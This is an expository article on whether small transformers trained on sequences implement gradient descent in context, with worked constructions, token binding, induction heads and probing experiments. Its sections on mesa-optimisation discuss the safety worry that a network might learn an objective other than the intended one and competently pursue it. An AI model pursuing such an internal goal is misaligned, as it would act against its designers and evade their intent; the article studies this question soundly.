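# When transformers trained on sequences learn to optimise in context: the effects of noise, class imbalance and discrete tokens

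## What it means for a transformer to optimise in context

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, takes a sequence as input and, at each position, combines information from several positions to produce an output. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, and the weights then normally stay fixed. A transformer can still use information in its input to improve its predictions, which often get better as the input grows longer. Researchers call this in-context learning. One proposed explanation is that the network fits a small model to its input as it runs, using a procedure such as gradient descent. Small transformers trained on synthetic data do this in some settings but not others, and people disagree about whether to call them optimisers when they do.

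### A sequence with an unknown rule

If each number in the sequence 2, 1, 0.6 is a fixed multiple of the one before, plus a little noise, the multiple is probably near 0.5 and the next number near 0.3. For the sequence 3, −2.9, 3.1, the multiple would be near −1, so a network could not predict both sequences well using a single multiple stored in its weights.

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers on a larger version of this puzzle. Each element was a vector $s_t$, and in the simplest task the next element was $s_{t+1} = W s_t$ plus noise, where $W$ was a random orthogonal matrix (one that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length). They drew a new $W$ for every sequence, so a network could not reach the lowest training error by memorising one matrix. It had to infer the matrix from the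 elements so far. After training, with the weights frozen, prediction error on new sequences fell as each sequence unfolded.

Falling error describes a network's behaviour, and it may not be surprising. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that it follows predictably from ordinary training on sequences, especially when the source is non-ergodic, meaning that one sequence, however long, does not show the statistics of the whole collection. The puzzle above is non-ergodic because $W$ is fixed within each sequence but varies between sequences. Their argument holds for any architecture, so it does not identify the mechanism. Error would fall with context if a network found the earlier element most similar to the current one and copied whatever followed it, but also if it estimated $W$ and applied the estimate. A transformer that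 optimises in context does something like the estimation, and telling the two mechanisms apart requires some detail about attention.

### Attention

A transformer receives its input as tokens. In a language model a token is a word or a piece of one, which the network converts into a vector; in the experiments above each token is usually just the observed vector $s_t$. Write $e_t$ for the vector at position $t$. An attention layer multiplies each $e_t$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_t = W_q e_t$, a key $k_t = W_k e_t$ and a value $v_t = W_v e_t$. It then changes each token by adding a weighted sum of values,

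$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + P\sum_{i=1}^{t} a_{t,i}\,v_i ,$$

where $P$ is another learned matrix. The sum stops at $t$, which makes the attention causal: nothing from later positions reaches position $t$, so the element that the model has to predict cannot leak into the prediction. The weights $a_{t,i}$ come from comparing the query at $t$ with the key at $i$. Linear attention uses the raw product and softmax attention exponentiates and normalises it:

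$$a_{t,i}^{\text{linear}} = k_i^\top q_t, \qquad a_{t,i}^{\text{softmax}} = \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q_t)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(k_j^\top q_t)} .$$

Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so the layer averages the values. One large query-key product can take nearly all the weight, which makes it easy to copy a single earlier token. Linear weights can be negative, and their sum can grow with the length of the context; *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides by $t-1$ to compensate. Despite its name, linear attention is cubic in its input, because queries, keys and values all come from the same tokens and every term multiplies three token vectors together. Sums of products are still much easier to analyse than exponentials, and most proofs in this field concern linear attention, although the standard transformer uses softmax. A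 full transformer also runs several attention heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices, and alternates attention with small feed-forward networks that act on each position separately.

### Two losses

Training adjusts all the weights together, written $\theta$, to reduce the error of the model's prediction $f_t$ at every position, averaged over many sequences:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big\|s_{t+1} - f_t(s_1,\dots,s_t;\theta)\big\|^2\Big].$$

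This squared error is the next-token loss for vectors. For text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token.

A statistician with a single sequence in hand, wanting to estimate its rule, would write down a different loss. Let $\Phi$ be a candidate for the unknown $W$. Its misfit to the transitions seen so far is

$$L_t(\Phi) = \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\big\|s_{i+1} - \Phi s_i\big\|^2 .$$

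Minimising $L_t$ is least squares, and the answer has a closed form, $\hat\Phi = \big(\sum_i s_{i+1}s_i^\top\big)\big(\sum_i s_i s_i^\top\big)^{-1}$, provided that the inverse exists. In $n$ dimensions it does not exist until the sequence has supplied $n$ independent transitions, and before then many matrices fit equally well. Ridge regression settles the choice by adding a penalty on large entries of $\Phi$. Gradient descent reaches the minimum gradually instead, by repeating the step

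$$\Phi \leftarrow \Phi - \eta\,\nabla L_t(\Phi), \qquad \nabla L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1}(\Phi s_i - s_{i+1})\,s_i^\top ,$$

with a step size $\eta$. For the sequence 2, 1, 0.6 the pairs are (2, 1) and (1, 0.6), and least squares gives a multiple of $(2\times1 + 1\times0.6)/(4+1) = 0.52$. Gradient descent from zero with $\eta = 0.1$ moves to 0.26, then to 0.39, and closes in on 0.52. After a single step from zero the forecast is $\eta\sum_i s_{i+1}(s_i^\top s_t)$, a sum of earlier elements weighted by products of vectors, which is the form of linear attention and the reason one attention layer can take the step.

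The weights $\theta$ change only during training, in response to many sequences. If a network represents the matrix $\Phi$ at all, it does so only in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing one input, and it starts afresh on the next sequence. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesise that training on $\mathcal{L}$ produces a network whose activations minimise $L_t$ with a gradient-based method. If so, $L_t$ is the in-context objective.

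### Why sequences differ from lists of examples

Much of the theory instead concerns few-shot training, in which each prompt is a list of input-label pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ followed by a query input, and the training loss measures only the error on the query's label. The inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, and a hidden rule that is new for each prompt maps them to labels. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* that this independence is unrealistic for language, where each token depends on the ones before it.

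Autoregressive training, in which the model predicts each element of a sequence from the elements before it, changes the problem in three ways. First, the same weights have to give good predictions after two elements and after two hundred. Second, the sequence isn't already divided into input-target pairs. $s_5$ is both the target for $s_4$ and the input whose target is $s_6$, so some layer must first copy neighbouring elements into one position, which is called token binding. Third, the inputs depend on the rule. In a few-shot prompt, the inputs have the same typical size and spread whatever the hidden rule is, so training can tune a single step size to them. In a noiseless sequence, the first element and $W$ determine everything that follows, and one step size doesn't suit every sequence. In the numerical example, one step from zero lands exactly on the least-squares answer for 2, 1, 0.6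 if $\eta = 0.2$, but the sequence 20, 10, 6 follows the same rule and needs a step size a hundred times smaller.

Zheng and colleagues studied one layer of linear attention trained on noiseless sequences with a diagonal $W$. They proved that when the first element of each sequence has independent Gaussian coordinates, training converges to one gradient step on the least-squares loss, but the resulting predictor fails to recover the rule. In earlier proofs for few-shot training of the same kind of layer, the learned step did solve the regression problem.

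The transfer is imperfect in the other direction too. Von Oswald and colleagues gave few-shot regression prompts to transformers trained on sequences. Error rose for a while, then fell as examples accumulated, so some of the ability carried over, but performance was worse than it should have been because of the token binding. The network had learned to pair every element with its successor, so it correctly paired each input with its label, but also paired each label with the next, unrelated input. This makes $n-1$ spurious pairs in a list of $n$ examples. Tuning a separator token to go between the examples improved performance considerably.

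Neither training set-up closely resembles text. Sequences restore the dependence between tokens, but that dependence is much simpler than in English, because each vector is the previous one multiplied by a matrix.

### What counts as an optimiser

The vocabulary comes from AI safety research. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimiser because it runs no search itself; a person searched through possible designs to produce it.

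Training is an optimiser in this sense because it searches through possible weights, and Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser. If the network it produces also runs an optimisation procedure, that network is a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion it uses internally is its mesa-objective. The term does not imply that the network contains a separate agent. Their example is a network that predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks the plan with the best one.

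They also had a rough argument for when training should favour such networks. Suppose a model must be trained for $N$ situations that each need different behaviour. Training effort on the specifics is divided among all $N$, while effort at run time goes entirely into the current situation. As $N$ grows, optimising at run time looks better. They presented this as a toy model, but the experiments with a fresh $W$ for every sequence fit it rather well.

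The dispute over the word began with an earlier paper by von Oswald and colleagues on few-shot regression, in which trained linear attention layers closely matched gradient descent. A post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, summarised the paper under the title *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, and two commenters disagreed about the result. One, davidad, called it "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". The other, nostalgebraist, thought the label was vacuous. nostalgebraist argued that unless an optimiser must be able to switch to a different objective, every program is an optimiser, because one can always choose a function that is maximised by whatever the program does.

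On this view, we can say that the transformer implements gradient descent on squared error, as long as we don't mean that it contains a general gradient-descent routine that could be applied to other losses. The formula for the one-step forecast supports nostalgebraist's view, because it involves no calculation of the loss and no comparison of candidates. Minimising absolute error would require replacing each residual with its sign, which no prompt can make a linear attention layer do.

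Those who defended the label argued that the transformer meets the 2019 definition because gradient descent is an optimisation algorithm and squared error is an objective. Hubinger and colleagues also list learning algorithms among optimisers. But the same definition requires the objective to be explicitly represented, and nostalgebraist could deny that it is. The wording does not settle whether weights that compute the gradient of a loss thereby represent the loss. Requiring the objective to be switchable is also problematic. One participant asked whether a circuit would qualify if the prompt could switch it between three losses, or if someone had to edit one internal parameter to make the switch, and suspected that there was no clear cutoff.

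Requiring an optimiser to be able to switch objectives seems too strict. A least-squares routine in a statistics package can only minimise squared error, yet few people would hesitate to say that it optimises. The charge of vacuity can also be answered in this case, because nobody chose squared error after looking at the output. The hypothesis that a network takes $k$ gradient steps on $L_t$ predicts its output on contexts it has never processed, and often what its intermediate activations should contain. Either prediction could be wrong, so the hypothesis is worth testing whether or not we call the network an optimiser.

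There are other objections to the definition. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, another forum post, raises the concern that it might include sparse linear regression, or attention itself, which scans many inputs and reweighs them. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* argues that it excludes humans, who optimise mostly implicitly. Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, points out that it covers only processes that try out options and score them, and excludes controllers such as thermostats, which steer towards a target without search. Demski classes gradient descent as search but adds that a filter that runs only once has limited power. Much the same seems true of a single gradient step. Hubinger and colleagues had conceded in 2019 that there was no general and precise definition of "optimizer".

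### Fitting data and pursuing goals

Much of the interest in mesa-optimisers comes from a worry that a network might learn an objective different from the one its designers intended, then plan and act competently in the world to achieve it. Least squares in context does not involve this kind of planning, because $L_t$ only measures how well a matrix fits past data and includes no forecast of what the model's outputs will cause or preference among the consequences. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that the capacity for long-term planning is what would make internal optimisation dangerous, and that a transformer's fixed number of layers very likely rules out open-ended procedures such as tree search within a single pass.

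One defender of the label accepted that these networks are not planners, but concluded only that they undercut the argument that training would never find an internal optimisation algorithm worth learning. That seems right for the small networks concerned. There is also a modest parallel with the original worry, because the sequence-trained models that paired labels with unrelated inputs were still minimising their in-context objective. That objective was wrong for the data and led to a poor regression estimate.

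### Three questions to keep apart

A proof that only exhibits suitable weights shows that the architecture can express the algorithm, but does not show which weights training will produce.

Whether training finds those weights depends on the transformer's starting weights and training data as well as its architecture. Zheng and colleagues' proof of convergence, for instance, assumes a particular diagonal starting point and a condition on the distribution of the first element. More generally, Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the algorithms that a model could represent from those that a local search such as gradient descent can reach, since reaching a good solution may require passing through many bad ones.

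Low error is weak evidence that a trained transformer runs an optimisation algorithm on the data in its context, because it could also achieve low error by retrieving from the context or applying a memorised rule. Better evidence comes from comparing the model's outputs with the algorithm's on the same inputs, and from checking whether the model's activations contain the quantities the algorithm needs. A match on sequences like those in training may not hold when the noise, class balance or form of the tokens changes.

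## How one attention layer can take a gradient step

The forecast after one gradient step from zero has the same form as the output of linear attention. To make the two equal, we have to choose the layer's matrices and what each token contains. Choosing the matrices is easy, but ordinary tokens do not contain the right vectors, so a transformer needs an earlier layer to put them there.

### Tokens that hold an input and its label

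In few-shot regression a token can hold a whole example, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$. For this case von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave weights that make one linear attention head reproduce a gradient step on

$$L(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\Phi x_i - y_i\|^2 .$$

Starting from a matrix $\Phi_0$, the step changes it by

$$\Delta\Phi = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\Phi_0 x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top .$$

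An attention layer outputs changes to tokens, so it has no obvious place to put a change to a matrix. It doesn't need one. After the step, the residual on example $j$ is $(\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi)x_j - y_j$, which is the same as $\Phi_0 x_j - (y_j - \Delta\Phi x_j)$. Moving the model therefore has the same effect on the loss as leaving the model alone and subtracting $\Delta\Phi x_j$ from each label. The layer can do that subtraction with the matrices

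$$W_q = W_k = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_v = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ \Phi_0 & -I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I .$$

The query and key matrices keep the input and discard the label, so the attention weight between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top x_j$. The value matrix computes the residual $\Phi_0 x_i - y_i$ and writes it where the label sits. Adding up over the examples gives

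$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\Phi_0 x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top x_j = -\Delta\Phi\, x_j ,$$

and the layer adds this to the label, as required.

The query token has an input $x_{\text{test}}$ but no label, so the construction puts $-\Phi_0 x_{\text{test}}$ in the label's place. The layer turns this into $-(\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi)x_{\text{test}}$, and a final multiplication by $-1$ gives the updated model's prediction. The construction excludes the query token from the keys and values because its made-up label would add a false residual of $2\Phi_0 x_{\text{test}}$ to the sum. If $\Phi_0 = 0$, this residual is zero and the exclusion is unnecessary.

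Other weights also work. The output depends only on the products $PW_v$ and $W_k^\top W_q$, and doubling one product while halving the other leaves the output unchanged. Anyone comparing a trained layer with the construction has to correct for this scaling first.

### The same step on a sequence

In their later paper on sequences, von Oswald and colleagues gave each token three parts: an initial prediction, the current observation and the previous observation,

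$$e_t = \begin{pmatrix}\Phi_0 s_t\\ s_t\\ s_{t-1}\end{pmatrix}.$$

They then chose

$$PW_v = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \eta I & -\eta\Phi_0\\ 0&0&0\\ 0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_k^\top W_q = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 0&0&0\\ 0&I&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second matrix moves $s_t$ from the middle slot of the current token to the bottom slot, where it meets the previous observation in token $i$. The attention weight is therefore $s_{i-1}^\top s_t$, which measures how well the input of an old pair lines up with the current input. The first matrix takes the target in token $i$, subtracts the initial model's prediction of it, multiplies by $\eta$ and writes the result into the top slot. The sum over tokens is

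$$\eta\sum_{i=2}^{t}(s_i - \Phi_0 s_{i-1})\,s_{i-1}^\top s_t = -\eta\,\nabla L_t(\Phi_0)\,s_t .$$

Adding it to the initial prediction already in the top slot gives

$$e_t \leftarrow \begin{pmatrix}\big(\Phi_0 - \eta\nabla L_t(\Phi_0)\big)s_t\\ s_t\\ s_{t-1}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top slot now holds the prediction of a model that has taken one gradient step on all the transitions seen so far. The layer outputs only the product of the new matrix with $s_t$, not the matrix itself.

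Unlike the few-shot case, this setup needs no separate query token. Token $t$ contains both the latest complete pair, $(s_{t-1}, s_t)$, and the input for the next prediction, $s_t$, so it can safely supply a key and a value even when $\Phi_0$ is not zero. The same matrices work at every position. Causal attention stops the sum at $t$, so position 10 takes a step on $L_{10}$ and position 200 on $L_{200}$.

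### A worked example

In the sequence 1, 0.8, 0.64, each number is 0.8 times the one before, so the next is 0.512. This example starts with an estimated multiplier of 0 and uses a step size of 0.5.

Gradient descent uses the pairs (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.64). The gradient at zero is

$$-(0.8\times 1 + 0.64\times 0.8) = -1.312 ,$$

so the new multiplier is $0 + 0.5\times1.312 = 0.656$, and the prediction is $0.656\times0.64 = 0.41984$.

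The attention layer never calculates 0.656. Its tokens are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0.8, 1) and (0, 0.64, 0.8). The last entry of the first token is zero because there is no previous observation. At the third position the query is 0.64.

| Token | Key | Attention weight (key × 0.64) | Value after scaling by 0.5 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 0.8, 1) | 1 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.256 |
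| (0, 0.64, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.32 | 0.16384 |

The contributions add up to 0.41984, the same prediction.

This prediction is below the target of 0.512. Full least squares would divide by the sum of the squared inputs, giving $1.312/(1 + 0.64) = 0.8$ and an exact forecast, but the layer multiplies by a fixed $\eta$ instead. A better starting point helps. With an initial multiplier of 0.5, the residuals shrink to 0.3 and 0.24, the multiplier moves to 0.746, and the prediction becomes 0.47744. The attention sum again gives the same result, adding 0.15744 to an initial prediction of 0.32.

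### Why ordinary tokens do not fit

A transformer normally receives one observation per token, $e_t = s_t$. One linear attention head then computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} P W_v\, s_i\, s_i^\top\, W_k^\top W_q\, s_t ,$$

in which every $s_i$ meets itself. The gradient needs products of neighbours, $s_i s_{i-1}^\top$, and no choice of matrices will produce them.

A one-dimensional example shows the failure. Changing the multiplier from 0.8 to −0.8 turns the sequence 1, 0.8, 0.64 into 1, −0.8, 0.64. The squares of the elements and the last element stay the same. The head must therefore give the same output for both sequences, although the next element is 0.512 in the first and −0.512 in the second.

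Extra components can get round this without producing a gradient step. *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (Sander, Giryes and colleagues, 2024) analysed one layer of linear attention on ordinary tokens, with several heads and a learned weight for each pair of positions. The sequences were noiseless, and $W$ was diagonal with complex entries of absolute value one. The layer took its query from the second-to-last token, which brings neighbouring elements together, and did not add its input to its output. Weights that give zero training loss recover $W$ by multiplying the last element by the complex conjugate of the one before it, which is the same as division for numbers of absolute value one. This is exact on such data, but it ignores all but two elements of the context and needs at least as many heads as the data have dimensions. The content of the tokens can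 therefore change which algorithm the layer learns as well as how accurate it is.

### Binding tokens with a softmax layer

An earlier attention layer can build the tokens that the gradient step needs. Sander and colleagues describe a way to do this with two softmax heads that attend by position alone, using the positional encoding (numbers marking each token's place) that a transformer usually receives. One head attends to the current position and writes $s_t$ into the middle slot. The other attends to the previous position and writes $s_{t-1}$ into the bottom slot. Together they produce $(0, s_t, s_{t-1})$, the three-part token with $\Phi_0 = 0$.

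Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so the copy is approximate, but a larger gap between scores can make the error as small as we like. For example, if a head scores the previous position 10 higher than each of 49 others, the previous position gets about 99.8 per cent of the weight.

Linear attention can, in theory, copy too. If the positional codes are perpendicular unit vectors, the dot product of a code with itself is one and with any other code is zero, so a head can select a single position exactly. But von Oswald and colleagues could not train two-layer networks with linear attention in the first layer on few-shot prompts that put inputs and labels in separate tokens. With softmax in that layer, training succeeded, but it took about ten times as long as when each input already shared a token with its label, and the time varied a lot between random starts.

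That experiment also gave an early sign of binding. During training, they measured how much the first layer's output at each token changed in response to small changes in the other tokens. The output became sensitive to the neighbouring token, and to no other, shortly before the network's error dropped to that of gradient descent. The final error matched one gradient step and not two, as one would expect if the first of the two layers did the copying. (Attention in these networks was not causal, so an input's token could take the label from the token after it. In a sequence model the copying has to go the other way.)

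### Evidence from models trained on sequences

von Oswald and colleagues later looked for binding in seven-layer softmax transformers that received ordinary tokens and learned only to predict the next one. They used linear probes, which are linear regressions that predict some quantity from a network's activations. Once the transformer was trained, a probe could recover $s_{49}$ almost perfectly from the first layer's output at position 50, but its error rose quickly for anything further back.

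A probe can sometimes succeed by computing a quantity from related information, but that is unlikely here because the matrix linking $s_{49}$ to $s_{50}$ was different in every sequence, so no single linear map recovers $s_{49}$ from $s_{50}$. The first layer had to bring in information from the earlier position.

They also plotted the first layer's attention weights, averaged over 2,048 sequences. Essentially all the weight fell on the current and previous positions. This pattern matches Sander and colleagues' construction and did not depend on the data.

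Probably the most persuasive result comes from a harder task, in which each observation showed only a low-dimensional projection of a hidden state. A single observation no longer determines the state, but several in a row can, so least squares still works if each token combines enough of them. In models trained on this task, probes at position 50 recovered the observations at positions 46 to 49. The first layer thus copied from further back when the regression required more history, which would be hard to explain if it simply copied the previous token by default.

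Probes show that information is present but not whether later layers use it. In another test, the researchers replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear attention layer trained to imitate it. When the observations had enough dimensions, replacing any layer after the first did little harm, but a linear layer did not work in place of the first. That makes sense if the first layer's role is to select single positions sharply, which softmax does well.

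### The first half of an induction head

Language-model researchers had already found this copying step in a circuit that completes repeated patterns. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes how the circuit predicts "c" after "a b c a b". A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before, so the position holding "c" also stores the fact that "b" preceded it. In a later layer, an induction head at the final "b" attends to the position preceded by "b" and copies the "c" there to the output. The circuit doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so researchers can look for these heads with random tokens. They feed a model a random sequence followed by a copy of itself and measure how much each head attends to the previous position, or to the token that followed the current one the first time.

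The induction-head circuit needs two layers for the same reason the gradient step does. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the token to be copied and the later token that should trigger the copying share no information at first. An earlier layer has to add the shared information.

After binding, the two mechanisms are closer than their names suggest. Both use the current element as the query, the input of each old pair as the key, and its successor as the value. If the gradient step starts from $\Phi_0 = 0$, they differ only in how they turn products into weights:

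$$\hat s_{t+1}^{\text{gradient}} = \eta\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} s_{i+1}\,(s_i^\top s_t), \qquad \hat s_{t+1}^{\text{induction}} = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} s_{i+1}\,\frac{\exp(\beta s_i^\top s_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t-1}\exp(\beta s_j^\top s_t)} .$$

Here $\beta$ sets how sharply the induction head concentrates on the best match. For the sequence 1, 0.8, 0.64, its forecast is a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.64, so it lies between them and cannot equal the correct answer, 0.512, whatever $\beta$ is. Unlike a linear model, which can extrapolate, an induction head can only retrieve or blend values that have already occurred.

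This also means that we cannot infer from a previous-token head which calculation follows it. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, trained transformers with squared error on continuous vectors, much as in the sequence experiments, but on a retrieval task. The context consisted of independent random vectors. The query was correlated with only one of them, at an unknown position, and the target was a noisy transformation of the vector after it. Two-layer networks developed previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, both when the loss fell sharply. In a simplified attention model, Gonon and colleagues also observed that the weights grew during training in a direction that made attention select a single match more and more sharply, whereas a gradient step requires near-linear behaviour.

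On linear sequences there is a good reason to prefer the other second half. von Oswald and colleagues compared the induction formula, with the best $\beta$, against regularised least squares as they raised the dimension of the data and kept the amount of context per dimension fixed. The error of least squares hardly changed, but the error of the induction formula grew, because in high dimensions even the best match in the context is usually not very similar to the current input.

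### Expressing the step and learning it

The algebra proves that one linear attention layer can take the gradient step if it receives suitable tokens, but it does not prove that training would produce these matrices rather than one of the many other possible sets.

Softmax attention does not express the step exactly. When the query-key products are small, $\exp(u)$ is close to $1 + u$, so softmax weights are roughly proportional to the linear weights plus a constant. The constant adds an unwanted average of the values to the output. von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head could not match gradient descent, and showed that a second head can approximately cancel the constant by subtracting it.

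The experiments with linear attention are much more encouraging. In the few-shot case, one layer trained on prompts of ten noiseless examples with ten-dimensional inputs made almost the same predictions as a gradient step with a tuned step size. Averaging the trained matrices with the constructed ones, after correcting for scale, gave a layer that did just as well. When the inputs were larger than any in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse together, so the match also held outside the training range.

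One layer trained on sequences gave a similar result. By adjusting $\eta$ and $\Phi_0$, von Oswald and colleagues could fit the three-part construction to its outputs almost perfectly, and the trained matrices had the predicted block pattern. In both one-layer experiments, though, the researchers supplied tokens that already held the pairs, so the layer only had to learn the gradient step, not how to bind the pairs. Sander and colleagues call ready-made pairs a strong assumption, because a first layer can form them but is not guaranteed to.

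## What deeper trained models compute

One attention layer can take one gradient step, but under a causal mask, repeating that construction over six layers doesn't produce six gradient steps. Trained deep models do better than the repeated construction. Researchers have variously identified what these models compute as preconditioned gradient descent, Newton's method and ridge regression, which are more similar than their names suggest.

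### Why repeating the step fails

Without a causal mask, repeating the same layer performs successive steps of gradient descent. In the few-shot construction with $\Phi_0 = 0$, the first layer replaces each label with the residual left after one gradient step. A second layer with the same matrices uses those residuals as labels and takes another step. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023) proved in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* that after $\ell$ layers the token for example $j$ holds $y_j - w^{(\ell)}x_j$, where $w^{(\ell)}$ is the model after $\ell$ ordinary gradient steps.

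With a causal mask, token $j$ receives information only from examples 1 to $j$, so each position has its own model $w_j$:

$$w_j^{(\ell)} = w_j^{(\ell-1)} + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{j}\big(y_i - w_i^{(\ell-1)}x_i\big)\,x_i^\top .$$

A true gradient step at position 40 would use the residuals of model 40 on all forty examples. The formula instead uses the residual of model $i$ on each example $i$. In the first layer, these residuals are the same because every position starts from the same model. From the second layer on, the early models, which are based on very little data, introduce errors at later positions.

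Adding layers doesn't remove the bias. Ding and colleagues proved that the stack converges to a form of online gradient descent that goes through the examples once, in order, and changes the model just enough to fit each one exactly. Suppose there are two examples, both with input 1, and their labels are 1 and then 3. Least squares predicts the average, 2, but the causal stack converges to the last label, 3, and would still converge to the last label if there were a thousand noisy ones.

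Removing the noise helps only a little. Ding and colleagues ran the hand-built stack on forty noiseless examples with 16-dimensional inputs. As they added layers, the error on new queries kept falling with full attention but stayed above 0.1 with causal attention. Even in the limit of infinitely many layers, causal attention needed more than 100 examples to bring the error below 0.01, although 16 independent examples determine the rule exactly.

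Training does not have to produce this stack. Ding and colleagues also trained 24-layer softmax transformers on the same kind of problem. When all the layers had to share one set of weights, as in the hand-built stack, the error was 0.19 with causal attention and 0.0086 with full attention. With separate weights for each layer, the errors fell to 0.016 and 0.0025. Causal attention was still worse, but the causal model with separate weights had learned something considerably better than repeating the same step.

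### Preparing the input before the step

The second construction of von Oswald and colleagues avoids the bias by changing the order of the calculation. Add a ridge penalty $\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\Phi\|^2$ to the in-context loss $L_t$, and write

$$A_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} s_i s_i^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I, \qquad B_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} s_{i+1}s_i^\top .$$

The minimum is at $\hat\Phi = B_tA_t^{-1}$, so the best forecast is $B_t(A_t^{-1}s_t)$. One gradient step from zero gives $\eta B_t s_t$. The two differ only in the vector that $B_t$ multiplies, so if earlier layers replace the current input $s_t$ with $A_t^{-1}s_t$, a single gradient step gives the full ridge answer. Multiplying by $A_t^{-1}$ is a form of preconditioning.

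Linear attention cannot invert a matrix directly, but it can multiply by $A_t$ as often as there are layers. Start from $z^{(1)} = \alpha s_t$ and repeat

$$z^{(k+1)} = z^{(k)} + \alpha\big(s_t - A_t z^{(k)}\big).$$

When $z = A_t^{-1}s_t$, the bracket is zero and $z$ stops changing. The procedure converges to that point if $\alpha$ is small enough. The product $A_t z$ contains the sum $\sum_i s_i(s_i^\top z)$, which is linear attention with $z$ as the query and past observations as both keys and values, so one layer performs one refinement. Every layer uses the same observations as keys and values, so the estimate at position $t$ never depends on an unfinished estimate from an earlier position.

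For the sequence 1, 0.8, 0.64 with no penalty, $A_t = 1.64$ and $B_t = 1.312$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $z$ goes from 0.32 to 0.378 to 0.388, converging to $0.64/1.64 = 0.390$. Multiplying these values by $B_t$ gives forecasts of 0.420, 0.495 and 0.509, which approach the correct answer of 0.512.

Ordinary gradient descent from zero gives exactly the same forecasts after one, two and three steps. With a fixed step size, the forecasts always match because both procedures apply the same polynomial in $A_t$. Gradient descent builds up the polynomial in the model, while the attention layers build it up in the input, so you can't tell from the forecasts alone which procedure a network used.

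A network can speed this up by using a different $\alpha$ in each layer and by adding a multiple of the previous change in $z$, a kind of momentum. Von Oswald and colleagues include both in their construction.

### Six layers of linear attention

To test the construction, von Oswald and colleagues first trained networks made only of linear attention. The observations had ten dimensions, the sequences had 50 elements, and each token already contained the previous observation. A single layer, which takes one gradient step, did much worse than a layer that solved the ridge problem exactly. Six linear layers closed most of the gap.

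A six-layer stack computes a polynomial with an enormous number of terms, but the trained weights were surprisingly orderly. The products of the weight matrices split into square blocks, each close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Keeping one average for each block left 16 numbers per head in each layer instead of 3,200. The compressed network had the same test loss as the trained one, and averaging its weights with the trained weights barely raised the loss.

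Blocks of this kind mean that the network scales and adds whole vectors and takes their dot products, as the construction does. But the training data had no preferred direction, and that would favour such weights for many different algorithms. The 16-number formula was also too convoluted for the researchers to match term by term with their construction, so they used linear probes.

Von Oswald and colleagues fitted probes to recover the next observation, $s_{t+1}$, and separate probes to recover the preconditioned input, $A_t^{-1}s_t$. Both sets became more accurate in deeper layers and with longer contexts. In the pure construction, the forecast would appear only after the final step. Because it emerged gradually, they concluded that training had produced a hybrid, which reduces the in-context loss layer by layer while also improving the preconditioning. A $k$-layer network had nearly the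 same error as $k$ steps of their construction. This agreement is more convincing because they had tuned the construction's settings to minimise its error, not to match the network.

In a negative control, every sequence shared the same matrix $W$, so a network could store $W$ in its weights instead of estimating it. One linear layer did far better than a gradient step, and the weights had less structure. The probes for $A_t^{-1}s_t$ did poorly and barely improved with depth, so they don't succeed on every network trained on linear sequences.

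### Standard transformers and harder sequences

The same signs appeared in softmax transformers with feed-forward layers and ordinary tokens. Both probes improved with depth. As the context grew, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer models fell almost exactly as those of three and seven steps of the construction did. Each layer cannot correspond to exactly one step, because the first layer of the seven-layer model binds tokens, which leaves six layers for seven steps. The networks had several heads per layer as well as feed-forward layers, so some layers may do the work of more than one step.

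Von Oswald and colleagues extended the test to two kinds of sequence for which regression on single observations fails. In one, the partially observed task, each observation $s_t = Ch_t$ shows only part of a linearly evolving hidden state $h_t$, so the network has to combine several observations. Without noise, a matrix that maps one stack of $k$ observations to the next generally exists if the stack has at least as many entries as $h_t$. For example, a 15-dimensional state with five-dimensional observations requires $k = 3$.

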